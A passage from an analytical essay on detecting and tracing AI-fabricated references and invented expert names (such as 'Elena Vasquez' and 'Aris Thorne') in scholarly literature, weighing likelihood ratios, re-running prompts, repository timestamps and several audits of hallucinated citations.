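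More than half of those 104 names differ from a real package by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned informal package names from the same tutorials, or applied a real naming convention too broadly. An earlier version of the study listed 127 shared names, but 26 of its entries came from correct code. The models agreed on those because they were right, so their agreement is little evidence of descent.

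Package names are short, so they should be easier to hit on twice than a paper title of a dozen words. Xu and colleagues tested this for references by giving 13 models the same requests repeatedly. They measured stability as

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{unique titles}}{\text{total citations}}$$

so a model that never repeated a title would score 0. Invented references scored between 0.007 for Phi-4 and 0.226 for DeepSeek. Real ones reached 0.577, also for DeepSeek. GPT-5 scored 0.040 for inventions, which corresponds to 96 different titles in every 100 invented references.

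That gives some support for treating a shared fake title as evidence of copying. But the score averages over all of a model's inventions, so it may not reveal one title that recurs among many that never do. DeepSeek's score also varied widely between requests, with a standard deviation of 0.216, nearly as large as the average.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran each prompt three times on ten models. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or three runs. Naser concludes that real references are stable across runs and invented ones vary. But about one in nine of the repeated references had no match. Many of these were probably not pure inventions, since Naser thinks 58.3% of all the references the software classed as hallucinated likely refer to real papers, based on how similar their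 titles are to real ones. A model that misremembers a famous title the same way each time would produce such repeats.

Together, the tests suggest that most invented titles rarely recur, but a minority recur often. Finding out how often a particular title recurs requires testing that title.

### How much a match is worth

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Suppose that the author of a later document either copied the marker from an earlier one or got it by asking a model a comparable question. If the author copied it, a match is nearly certain. If the author asked a model, the documents match only with probability $p$, the fraction of comparable answers in which the model produces that marker. A match therefore favours copying by

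$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{copying})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{separate invention})} \approx \frac{1}{p}$$

With $p = 0.23$, the ratio is roughly 4 to 1, and with $p = 0.001$ it is 1,000 to 1. Both values of $p$ are illustrative. The first will come up again for a pair of invented names, and it equals Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate of $R$ only by coincidence.

The odds of copying are the 4 to 1 ratio multiplied by the prior odds, which are the odds of copying before anyone noticed the match. Copying is therefore four times as likely as separate invention only if the prior odds were even. If the two authors share an office, the prior odds might be high. If the earlier document is an obscure thesis in another language and the later author uses chatbots constantly, they might be 1 to 20 or lower. The table shows how much the prior odds change the result.

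| $p$ | Likelihood ratio | Probability of copying, from even prior odds | Probability of copying, from prior odds of 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | about 4 to 1 | 81% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 98% |

A very rare marker can therefore make up for an implausible route between the documents, but one that a model produces often cannot. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that both writers used a third source, such as a web page. A match favours a shared source over separate invention just as strongly as it favours copying, so it supports shared descent in general rather than copying in one direction.

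Searching through many documents also turns up coincidental matches. Someone who looks for a marker with $p = 0.001$ in 5,000 comparable documents written with the model's help should expect about five matches even if nobody copied. Comparing every document with every other produces as many coincidences from far fewer documents. One hundred documents make 4,950 pairs, so if each pair has a 0.001 chance of sharing a fake reference, about five pairs should share one. The likelihood ratio for any one of those pairs is still 1,000 to 1, but the prior odds are much lower for a pair found by such a search than for two documents that somebody already had reason to connect.

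People notice a fake reference because it keeps appearing, and a marker that a model produces often will keep appearing. Because of this selection effect, the markers people notice are likely to have a higher $p$ than typical inventions, so the low average stability in Xu and colleagues' test is a poor guide to them.

### Evidence that separates the two

Errors in a reference's secondary details are usually the best evidence of whether it was copied or invented again. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes an earlier finding that ChatGPT, when asked again, returned the same fake titles with different years and PMIDs, the ID numbers for papers in the medical database PubMed.

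Each wrong detail that two papers share therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio, provided that the errors are independent. Suppose a model produces the title in 23% of answers, the same wrong year in 20% of those, and the same wrong page range in 1% of the answers that have both. The combined $p$ is 0.00046, so a full match favours copying by more than 2,000 to 1. These numbers are again made up, and it is easy to overstate how independent the errors are. For example, a wrong volume number adds almost no evidence if it follows from the wrong year.

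False co-authors can make even a citation of a real paper traceable. In the partly false references that Niimi collected, GPT-4.1 tended to get the first author, year and title right and fill in the rest plausibly. It credited "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", by Xuezhe Ma and seven others, to Ma and four other people, and named the wrong conference.

Errors in longer passages can reveal copying in the same way. Simkin and Roychowdhury recount a study of papers that quoted a passage by the philosopher Ortega. An earlier article by Cole and Cole had introduced three distortions into the passage. Of the seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions. Someone quoting directly from Ortega's book would have been very unlikely to make even one of them.

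Differences between two references can be as informative as similarities. If the earlier paper gives no page numbers for a fake article and the later paper does, the later author did not copy them from the earlier paper. But a chatbot can now "complete" a reference pasted into it, so an extra detail no longer rules out copying as firmly as it would have for Maas. Reference software and copy editors can also change details.

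Dates can rule out copying but cannot establish it. Copying is possible only if the later author could have seen the earlier text, so the relevant dates are when the earlier document first became public, perhaps as a preprint, and when the later author submitted theirs. If journals received two papers in the same week, before either was online, it is unlikely that one was copied from the other. The dates also need checking. Tay found the ghost reference that has 43 citations in papers dated 2019 and 2021, which would rule out ChatGPT as its origin if those dates are right. He warns, however, that the papers are so poor that their dates may be wrong.

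A citation count can also combine references that differ. Tay thinks the 43 citations probably have several causes, including people who copied the ghost reference from a reference list and models that invented slightly different versions of it. Google Scholar's loose matching could have merged those versions into one record. Anyone tracing the ghost reference should therefore check how each paper printed it.

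Access to the earlier text is often the easiest thing to check. The later paper may cite the earlier one, share an author with it or come from the same laboratory. Simkin and Roychowdhury also describe an older study in which Broadus used a similar test. A renowned book had misquoted an article's title, and Broadus examined 148 papers that cited both the book and the article. Thirty-four of them repeated the book's error. Simkin and Roychowdhury suspect that many of the authors had copied both references from a third reference list. A citation of the earlier document therefore shows that the author knew of it, but not that the marker came from it.

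The references around a fake citation can show whether it was copied. People who copy tend to take several references at once, so a fake that appears among the same obscure references in two papers, in the same order, is very likely a copy. Simkin and Roychowdhury found misprints in which everything was right except a completely different page number, which the citing author had probably taken from the next reference in the list. Famous neighbours are weaker evidence, because Xu and colleagues found that models repeatedly suggest the same famous papers. A chatbot could therefore give two unrelated authors the same three classics along with the same fake.

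Xu and colleagues chose not to identify the papers with invalid references, so outsiders cannot apply any of these tests to the reference that appeared in 16 of them. Copying is still a reasonable guess, particularly if some of the papers predate ChatGPT.

### Re-running the prompt

The remaining test is to ask the model repeatedly and count how often the marker appears, which estimates $p$ directly. Showing that a marker is rare takes many runs. A marker with $p = 0.23$ would be absent from ten straight runs about 7% of the time, so its absence from ten runs is weak evidence that it is uncommon. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.001, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without the marker appearing.

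The tester also has to guess what the original user typed. A chatbot's answer often changes with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and a setting called temperature, which controls how random the output is. A high count shows that repeated invention was possible, but a low count doesn't rule it out, because the tester may have asked the wrong question.

Companies also withdraw models, and outsiders can then no longer ask them the same question. A model's name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. Churilov used DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", which was nominally version V3.2 at the time, but some responses from that period were labeled V4 Flash, a different model. Testing a successor is a poor substitute, because it may not repeat the old model's inventions and may produce new ones.

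Web search also undermines the test, because the model may find the documents that the tester is trying to explain. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate the nonexistent paper with 43 citations, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a post by the supposed authors exposing the fake, but its answers changed with the wording of the prompt. A tester who counted such answers as repeated invention would be wrong, because the chatbot was copying from pages it had found.

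Switching search off does not entirely solve this, since a newer model may have seen the marker in training. Tay doubts that errors as rare as ghost references have much influence in training, though he knows of no study that has tested this. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that a rare error can survive in a model, at least when the model is prompted with a snippet of the original text.

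Re-running works best with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. A tester with the right version can run it offline years later, and the marker's spread since then won't affect the output.

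## Invented names that point to a particular model

A marker that a model produces repeatedly is poor evidence that one document copied another, but it might identify the model. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tried this with the names chatbots give to imaginary experts. They asked each model for such experts, noted the names it produced most often, and searched the web for those names.

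The idea came from an earlier project on detecting what a model has been taught in additional training. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) gave retrained models an almost empty opening, such as the word "The", and amplified the differences between their predictions and those of the original models. The retrained models had learned false facts about five unrelated subjects, including baking and Roman concrete, and for all five they produced an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents, and she appeared in 25–56% of the documents for four of the subjects. When the researchers looked for her online, they found many similar experts.

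### Asking models for imaginary experts

Brzozowski and Chung tested nine versions of Claude, GPT models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirty prompts asked for a single expert and another 30 asked for a pair. Claude and Gemini also received 30 prompts asking for three. Some prompts requested a scene or a biography, and others only a name and a field. The researchers used a temperature of 1.0, did most of the runs in March 2026, and added some newer versions in May.

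Claude's favourites were Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained each name.

| Claude version | Vasquez, when asked for one expert | Vasquez, when asked for a pair | Chen, when asked for a pair | Both, when asked for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 66 | 60 | 30 | 23 |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 30 | 37 | 27 | 20 |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 16 | 23 | 20 | 13 |
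| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 6 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 23 | 27 | 23 | 10 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 30 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 (2026) | 23 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 (2026) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Gemini named Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about a single expert, and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers about two. GPT's most common name was Elara Voss, which appeared in at most 23% of answers about a single expert and was not regularly paired with another name. Opus 4 often added Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo to the usual Claude pair. All three appeared in 20% of its answers about three experts, but Sonnet 4 never produced that trio.

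These rates come from the paper's tables, which sometimes differ from its text. Vasquez's rate in Sonnet 4 is 73% in the text, but 66% in one table and 67% in another. Both table figures probably represent 20 answers out of 30. The text also describes the decline in her rate as monotonic, but her rate for single experts rose from 6% in Sonnet 4.5 to 30% in Opus 4.5.

### How much 30 answers can show

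The 23% for Sonnet 4 is seven answers out of 30. If the prompts were a random sample of such requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 41%. For one answer out of 30, it would run from 0.6% to 17%. The two intervals overlap, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

The evidence for the overall decline is much stronger. The three oldest versions produced the couple in 17 of 90 answers, and the four newest in 3 of 120. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though it may not hold for other prompts.

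Brzozowski and Chung also claim that the two names appear together far more often than chance would predict. Their figures for Sonnet 4 hardly support this. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its answers about pairs and Chen in 30%, so if the names were independent, both would appear in 18%, compared with the actual 23%. The pattern is clearer across all nine versions, which produced both names together 26 times. But that is still only about double the 13 that independence would predict, and some of the excess could come from prompts that suit both names.

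They interpret the decline as active suppression of the names when new versions came out. That might be true, but the decline doesn't prove it. Each version has new training data and may have new training methods, and either could change the names a model uses most without anybody intending it. Elena Vasquez had already replaced Elena Rodriguez in this way, as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows. A statement from the company would be much better evidence of suppression.

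There is also good evidence that one of the names, "Marcus Chen", persisted. In *AI Names*, Voss, a blogger who had noticed his own surname in Claude's answers, describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a character's name 100 times for each of several roles. For a software developer in a novel, it answered "Marcus Chen" all 100 times. In Brzozowski and Chung's test, the same version never gave that name in its 30 answers about single experts. Most of their prompts asked for scientists and scholars, so the profession may explain the difference.

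Suppressing a name can also create a new marker. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, told each of 20 models to avoid a list of the 20 names it had used most in stories, and other names took over. Gemma 3 had used Tiber most often, and with Tiber banned it used Hemlock 44 times in about 200 stories. If Anthropic did suppress Elena Vasquez, somebody tracing text from newer versions should look for the name that replaced it.

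### Which model a name points to

A name identifies a model only if other models rarely produce it. Brzozowski and Chung's tables give each model family's rates only for its own most common names, so they don't show how often GPT or Gemini produces the Claude couple. There is some overlap, since Claude answered "Elara Voss", the supposed GPT name, three of the 100 times Voss asked it to name "the protagonist" of a novel.

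Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, compare models directly, though only on first names. They collected 5,000 stories from each of four models, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". The table shows how often three names appeared per million words.

| Name | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
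| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

The name Mara distinguishes these GPT and Gemini models very well, because it was about 20,000 times as frequent in the GPT stories as in the Gemini ones. Elias is a weaker marker because it was only 12 times as frequent in Gemini's stories as in GPT's. If people used GPT for 12 times as many stories, a story with an Elias would be about equally likely to come from either model. Attribution therefore depends partly on how much people use each model, which outsiders can only estimate.

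The name Elara points mainly to OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also found it among the three most frequent names for several Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and DeepSeek models, but not for the GPT models they tested. The surname may make "Elara Voss" more specific to GPT, but "Elara" alone is a poor reason to suspect GPT.

Hamilton and Mimno think the overlap may come from shared training data. They searched OLMo's training data, which is public, and found the most common story words, including these three names, in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of training. They think other current models probably learned from some of the same material. If so, a name could appear in several model families without any having learned it from another.

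Names can also pass from one model to another. The models that produced Dr. Rodriguez belonged to the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families and had learned the name from documents written by Claude. The amplification exaggerates how often the name would appear in ordinary use, but a reader who found it in text from one of these models and attributed the text to Claude would be wrong. In 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Brzozowski warns that attribution may become less accurate as text containing these names feeds back into training data.

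### Searching the web for the names

Brzozowski and Chung next ran Google searches for the names. They collected 515 pages for the Claude couple, 89% of which had both names in the title or description. For Elara Voss, the figure was 100% of 816 pages. These percentages mostly reflect the search queries, nearly all of which contained the names. They don't measure what share of AI-generated pages use the names, or what share of pages with the names are AI-generated. To measure either share, the researchers would need pages sampled without reference to the names.

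Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that real people are also called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, so they looked for a person with the right name, field and institution. They report finding none in the cases they document. The test is sensible but can miss someone with little presence online. Brzozowski and Chung concede that some of the names might belong to real researchers.

The most convincing examples have other signs of fabrication. One therapy clinic's staff page listed an Elena Vasquez and two colleagues, but loaded their portraits from Unsplash, a stock photo site. A volcano website's team page described Vasquez as having spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, a volcano in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Chen as a veteran of eleven eruptions. The site predates language models, so the researchers think someone later added AI-generated pages to it.

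404 Media describes two more cases. Research Gold, a company that sold medical research it claimed was human-made, listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder and removed the name after 404 Media reported that the research was AI-generated. A false Facebook rumour about Alex Pretti, a nurse whom US Border Patrol agents had killed, also quoted an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez", an attribution traced by the fact-checking site Snopes. In both cases the name was a good reason to investigate, but it was not enough on its own to establish the falsehood.

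### Zenodo records and server timestamps

The largest group of documents came from Zenodo, a repository run by CERN where anyone with a free account can post a paper and get a DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journal titles they had seen on papers by the invented authors, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Of the 1,661 records they found, six were real papers from a journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 had DOIs issued through Zenodo.

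Neither title matches a journal in Crossref. Both have websites, but the DOIs printed on their papers are not registered anywhere. The sites also list real ISSNs, the numbers that identify journals, as their own, and one of these belongs to a Chinese journal called *Functional Materials*. The DOIs on the Zenodo records, by contrast, work.

The records list publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of their DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. Brzozowski and Chung count 991 uploads in March and 666 in April. These add up to 1,657, two more than the total, so at least one of the figures must be slightly wrong.

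The registration date is much more reliable than the publication date because the uploader doesn't choose it. DataCite's *What is the difference between the "created", "registered" and "published" date* explains that the "published" date comes from the information supplied with the record, while the "registered" date is when the DOI entered the global system that directs readers to the work. A paper whose DOI was registered in March 2026 could not have had that DOI in 2021, whatever date appears on its first page. DataCite's *How can I query the REST API to retrieve results* explains how to filter records by either date, so anyone can repeat the check.

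Researchers often post an article in a repository years after publication, so a gap between the dates does not prove backdating, though Brzozowski and Chung treat it as proof. Here, however, the claimed journals appear not to exist, and none of the 1,655 records links to a publisher's version, so deliberate backdating is by far the most likely explanation. The timestamp shows only when somebody registered the record, so a model could have written the paper months earlier.

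The evidence that Claude supplied the author names is weaker. Brzozowski and Chung call all 1,655 records "ghost-authored", but Elena Vasquez appears on only 77 of them, less than 5%. Liam Chen is on 74 and Sofia Jensen on 48, and neither name was among the most common from any model in the tests. Even so, Vasquez was the most frequent author in a search that did not use her name. But that search used journal titles from papers by invented authors, so the sample was not entirely independent of the names.

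Her name doesn't identify a version of Claude either. Sonnet 4 used it so often that it should have appeared far more than 77 times if the uploader had prompted the model for a new author each time. The uploader might have used a newer version that rarely produces her name, mixed several models, or drawn names at random from a list that Sonnet 4 had written once.

### Dates on ResearchGate

Brzozowski and Chung also found 436 publications on ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers post papers. One profile listed 35 papers on subjects as different as oil refineries, farming and computer security, and none had any citations. A paper from October 2024 on that profile names both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as authors. Someone may have combined the output of two chatbots, or both names may have come from a single source that already included them from elsewhere.

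The researchers had dates for 239 of the publications and used them to estimate when the models were in use. They took the dates from the "citation_publication_date" field in each page's code, which they treat as the time of upload. However, under Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, sites should use this field for the date that other papers would cite, and a different field for the date of entry into a repository. If ResearchGate follows these guidelines, the dates could be whatever the uploader claimed, and would be less reliable than DataCite's timestamps.

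The October 2024 paper is dated seven months before the release of Sonnet 4. Either the date is wrong or an older model was already producing the name Elena Vasquez. The study tested no Claude version from before May 2025, so it can't rule out the second explanation. In either case, the name can't be used to date the paper to the period when Sonnet 4 was in use.

The number of ResearchGate pages containing the invented experts' surnames rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026. The number containing comparison surnames, such as Ramirez in place of Vasquez, stayed between 2 and 11 a month. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers collected up to 30 results for each search on the invented experts but apparently only 10 for each search on the comparison surnames.

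Even if the rise is real, it is poor evidence of when any particular model was in use, because surnames from three rival model families all became more common at the same time. Brzozowski and Chung accept that this rules out individual model releases as the immediate cause, and suggest that a wave of fake-paper generators adopted names from several models at once. But they still call the publication dates a reliable guide to when models were deployed in their abstract.

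An invented name can help narrow down when a document was written. The text probably dates from after the release of the first model known to favour the name, provided that someone has also tested earlier models. A trustworthy upload timestamp sets the latest possible date. If a server registered an Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen paper in March 2026, the names and timestamp would suggest a Claude model and a date between mid-2025 and that March, though the earlier limit is much less certain.

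### When two documents share the names

Finding the couple in two papers is weak evidence that one copied the other. At a rate of 23%, the likelihood ratio is only about 4 to 1, and with so few test answers, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 2 to 1 and 8 to 1.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured how often such coincidences occur in fiction. If a set of stories has $N$ named characters and $c_i$ of them have the name $i$, the probability that two characters picked at random share a name is

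$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

When the models chose names freely, the match rate averaged 7.3%, and it was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. None of these matches involved copying between stories.

People also copy the names. Brzozowski and Chung found an Elena Vasquez among the placeholder reviewers in a website template. Anyone who builds a site from it and forgets to replace the placeholders will publish her name without using a chatbot, much as conference authors published Elsevier's sample reference. A second website with an Elena Vasquez who had spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo would be much better evidence of copying than one with only the same name.

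## Counting invented references and following them through peer review

Proving that one reference is fake takes several searches, and proving that an AI system invented it often requires an admission. Nobody can do this for millions of references, so in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues measure the share of references that match no known work, subtract the share that already went unmatched before ChatGPT, and attribute the rest to AI.

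### Estimating the excess

The team collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. Most came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which are preprint servers where researchers post papers before peer review. arXiv covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers the social sciences. The rest came from a random 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

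Software looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, allowing for small differences in spelling. A language model then removed non-academic sources and re-read garbled titles. That left 1.54% of references unmatched, and a Google Scholar search found some of those.

Some real works still go unmatched, such as articles in journals that no database covers. Their share was fairly stable before ChatGPT, and it provides the baseline rate. To estimate the later increase, let $U_{ivt}$ be 1 if reference $i$, which cites a work in venue $v$ and appears in month $t$, is unmatched, and 0 if it is matched. Then

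$$U_{ivt} = \alpha + \epsilon_t + \gamma_v + \eta_{ivt}$$

The term $\gamma_v$ allows for venues whose articles are always hard to find, and $\eta_{ivt}$ is random error. The important term is $\epsilon_t$, the change in the probability that a reference is unmatched since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Multiplying $\epsilon_t$ by the number of references in a month gives the estimated number of references invented by AI that month.

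Suppose that 0.3% of references went unmatched in November 2022 and 0.7% do in some later month (these numbers are made up). The method attributes the extra 0.4% to AI. An unmatched reference from the later month therefore has a probability of 0.4/0.7, or 57%, of being an AI invention, though the method can't identify which ones are. Even after the rate has more than doubled, someone who traces an unmatched reference would be tracing an ordinary error 43% of the time.

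The last month in the analysis is August 2025.

| Collection | Estimated share of references invented by AI | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN's high rate rests on far fewer references than arXiv's. Its figures imply about 40,000 references that month, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv.

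Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, but that figure overstates the precision of the estimate. They had no data for the last four months of the year, so they estimated them by extending an exponential curve. Even if those months had only equalled August, they would have contributed about 51,000 references, more than a third of the total. The PubMed Central number also seems to be an extrapolation, because it implies about eleven times as many references a month as the 10% sample contains on average. Extrapolating from a random sample is reasonable, but "roughly 150,000" would be a fairer figure to report.

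Recent references might go unmatched more often simply because databases take time to add new works. A check in the supplement to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* mostly answers this objection. Eight students searched for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025, and the share they judged to be fake was broadly what the method predicted. The check can't show who invented the fake references, though, and paper mills may account for some of the increase.

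Most of the affected papers contain only a few fakes. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This makes tracing harder, because a large number of fakes in one reference list is among the better signs of AI use.

Authors named in hallucinated references were 22% less likely to match a known researcher than those in real references. But those who did match had published 69% more papers than the authors in comparable real references. This fits the idea that models tend to use familiar names when they make up a reference.

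### Fakes that have spread drop out of the count

The Google Scholar search misses fake references that several papers have copied. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if it appears in at least three Google Scholar records, or if it has a citation stub with at least three citations. They had a good reason for this rule, since many real works appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. But the ghost reference with 43 citations that Tay found would also count as real, and so would Elsevier's phantom reference.

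The main count therefore mostly measures how many fake references enter the literature and largely misses how often they are then copied. Repeating the count on the same papers a few years later might even give a lower number, because some of the fakes would by then have reached three records. The team also tried a threshold of two citations and found a similar trend, so the rise doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. But both thresholds leave out fakes that have been widely copied.

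To partly fill the gap, the team separately counted references that Google Scholar listed only because other papers cited them, even if only a few did. The share of such references had risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. The count includes fakes that have spread but also real works that no database lists, so its growth is more informative than its level.

### What moderators and reviewers catch

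Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, co-wrote the study, and the team had access to 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected since 2022. arXiv's moderators look mainly at titles and abstracts and do not check references systematically, though automated tools flag submissions with odd features, including unusual bibliographies.

By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in papers rejected by arXiv were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. (That implies a rate of 0.49% for accepted papers, not 0.39%, so the comparison probably used a slightly different estimate.) Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references were in accepted papers, because arXiv rejects few papers. The rejected papers contained about one million references, while the accepted ones, over a somewhat longer period, contained 44 million.

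To see what journals catch, the team tracked 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of these had been peer reviewed and published in a journal or conference proceedings, and 2,241 were available in PubMed Central under a suitable licence. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references in those preprints remained in the published version.

Reviewers did not necessarily catch the other 14.7%, since authors also cut references to save space or when they rewrite a section. To separate reviewers' catches from these ordinary cuts, one would need to know how many real references disappeared in the same revisions.

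Other evidence suggests that publishers catch a large proportion of problem citations before publication. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that his firm's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in publications. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

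These accounts fit with the 85.3% if journals stop fakes mainly by rejecting whole manuscripts. Such rejections wouldn't show up in the preprint study, which includes only papers that a journal eventually accepted. Shockman's comparison probably makes publishers look better at stopping fakes than they are, since many manuscripts with fake references would be weak enough to be rejected anyway. A rejected manuscript can also go to another journal with the same reference list.

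Conference reviewing seems to filter out some fakes too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Its software flagged at least one suspicious reference in 24.3% of submissions in the review round that fed into EMNLP 2025, and in 18.8% of the papers accepted there. This is weak evidence, because fewer than a fifth of those submissions were public, and across all the accepted papers only one flagged paper in ten turned out to contain a fake.

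A journal's influence is also a poor guide to how many hallucinated references it contains, except at the extremes. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found markedly fewer in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly more in the least influential tenth, but no consistent trend in between.

### Two audits of the same archive

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, only one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and for early 2026 (up to the seventh week) it was one in 277.

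The *Lancet* audit shows the same trend as the larger study but found far fewer fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice what the audit found in more than three years. In late 2025, about 0.013% of the references that Topaz's team checked for the audit were fabricated, while the rate from Zhao and colleagues is about 20 times as high.

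Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team checked. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed ID (PMID), which excluded 23% of references. A wholly invented paper has no PMID of its own. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that publishers or PubMed Central usually add these numbers automatically. If so, a fake gets one only when software wrongly matches it to a real paper, and the audit would have left out most fakes.

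The same reader found a 2025 materials science article with nine apparently fake references, one of them credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit didn't cover the article because PubMed doesn't index the journal.

Topaz's team also removed doubtful cases. A language model screened out likely formatting errors, and the team then searched four databases for the remaining references. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated. The team did not estimate how many fakes it had missed.

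A third count suggests that the *Lancet* total is much too low. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature* and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Those 65 are 1.6% of the publications screened, about seven times the *Lancet* rate for the same year, and further checks would probably have found more. If the rate held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from that year, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

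The *Lancet* audit is still the better source for finding a particular fake to trace, because it identifies individual references. For example, it found that 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. Retraction Watch gives the audit's total as 4,406 instead of 4,046, an error that could show where a later writer got the number.

Both teams date the sharp rise to mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz's team attributes the delay partly to the 100–200 days between submission and publication. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprints skip most of that wait and their rates rose at the same time. Zhao's team suggests that newer AI tools, which search the web and compile references automatically, may be responsible.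 The dates fit, but this is only a guess, and one might have expected search to reduce the number of fake references.

### Why conference counts differ

Audits of computer science conferences also disagree. AI detection company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and confirmed at least 100 fake references in 51 of them (1.1%), according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two likely fakes. That share is about five times GPTZero's, even though a paper needed two fakes to be counted.

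Russinovich and colleagues' definition explains part of the difference, since it includes real works with a substantially wrong author list. False alarms may explain another part, because GPTZero's total covers confirmed fakes and theirs covers likely ones. They used RefChecker, which flagged about half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's small test, but they re-checked unresolved references with a web search, which should have removed many of the false alarms.

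False alarms can easily outnumber invented references in a count. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports a check of 5,514 references in surveys of AI research, of which 939 (17%) went unmatched. Software had garbled 78.5% of those, another 16.4% had broken links, and only 5.1% seemed to be ghost references, or about 48 (0.9% of all the references). This may be an underestimate, because a reference counted as a ghost only if it scored below 25% on a similarity measure. A "Frankenstein" citation, made from pieces of real ones, could easily score higher.

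Sakai and colleagues avoided most false alarms by checking every flagged reference by hand. They counted a reference as fake if they found no such paper, or if it got at least two key details of the closest match wrong. Fakes appeared in 20 papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, including 3.7% of the papers at EMNLP, the last conference of the year. But they looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences, so they missed any fake credited to another journal.

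The table compares the share of papers with at least one fake, except in the last row, which requires two.

| Count | Papers examined | What counts as fake | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, 2025 | PMID doesn't fit and no database has the title | 0.2% |
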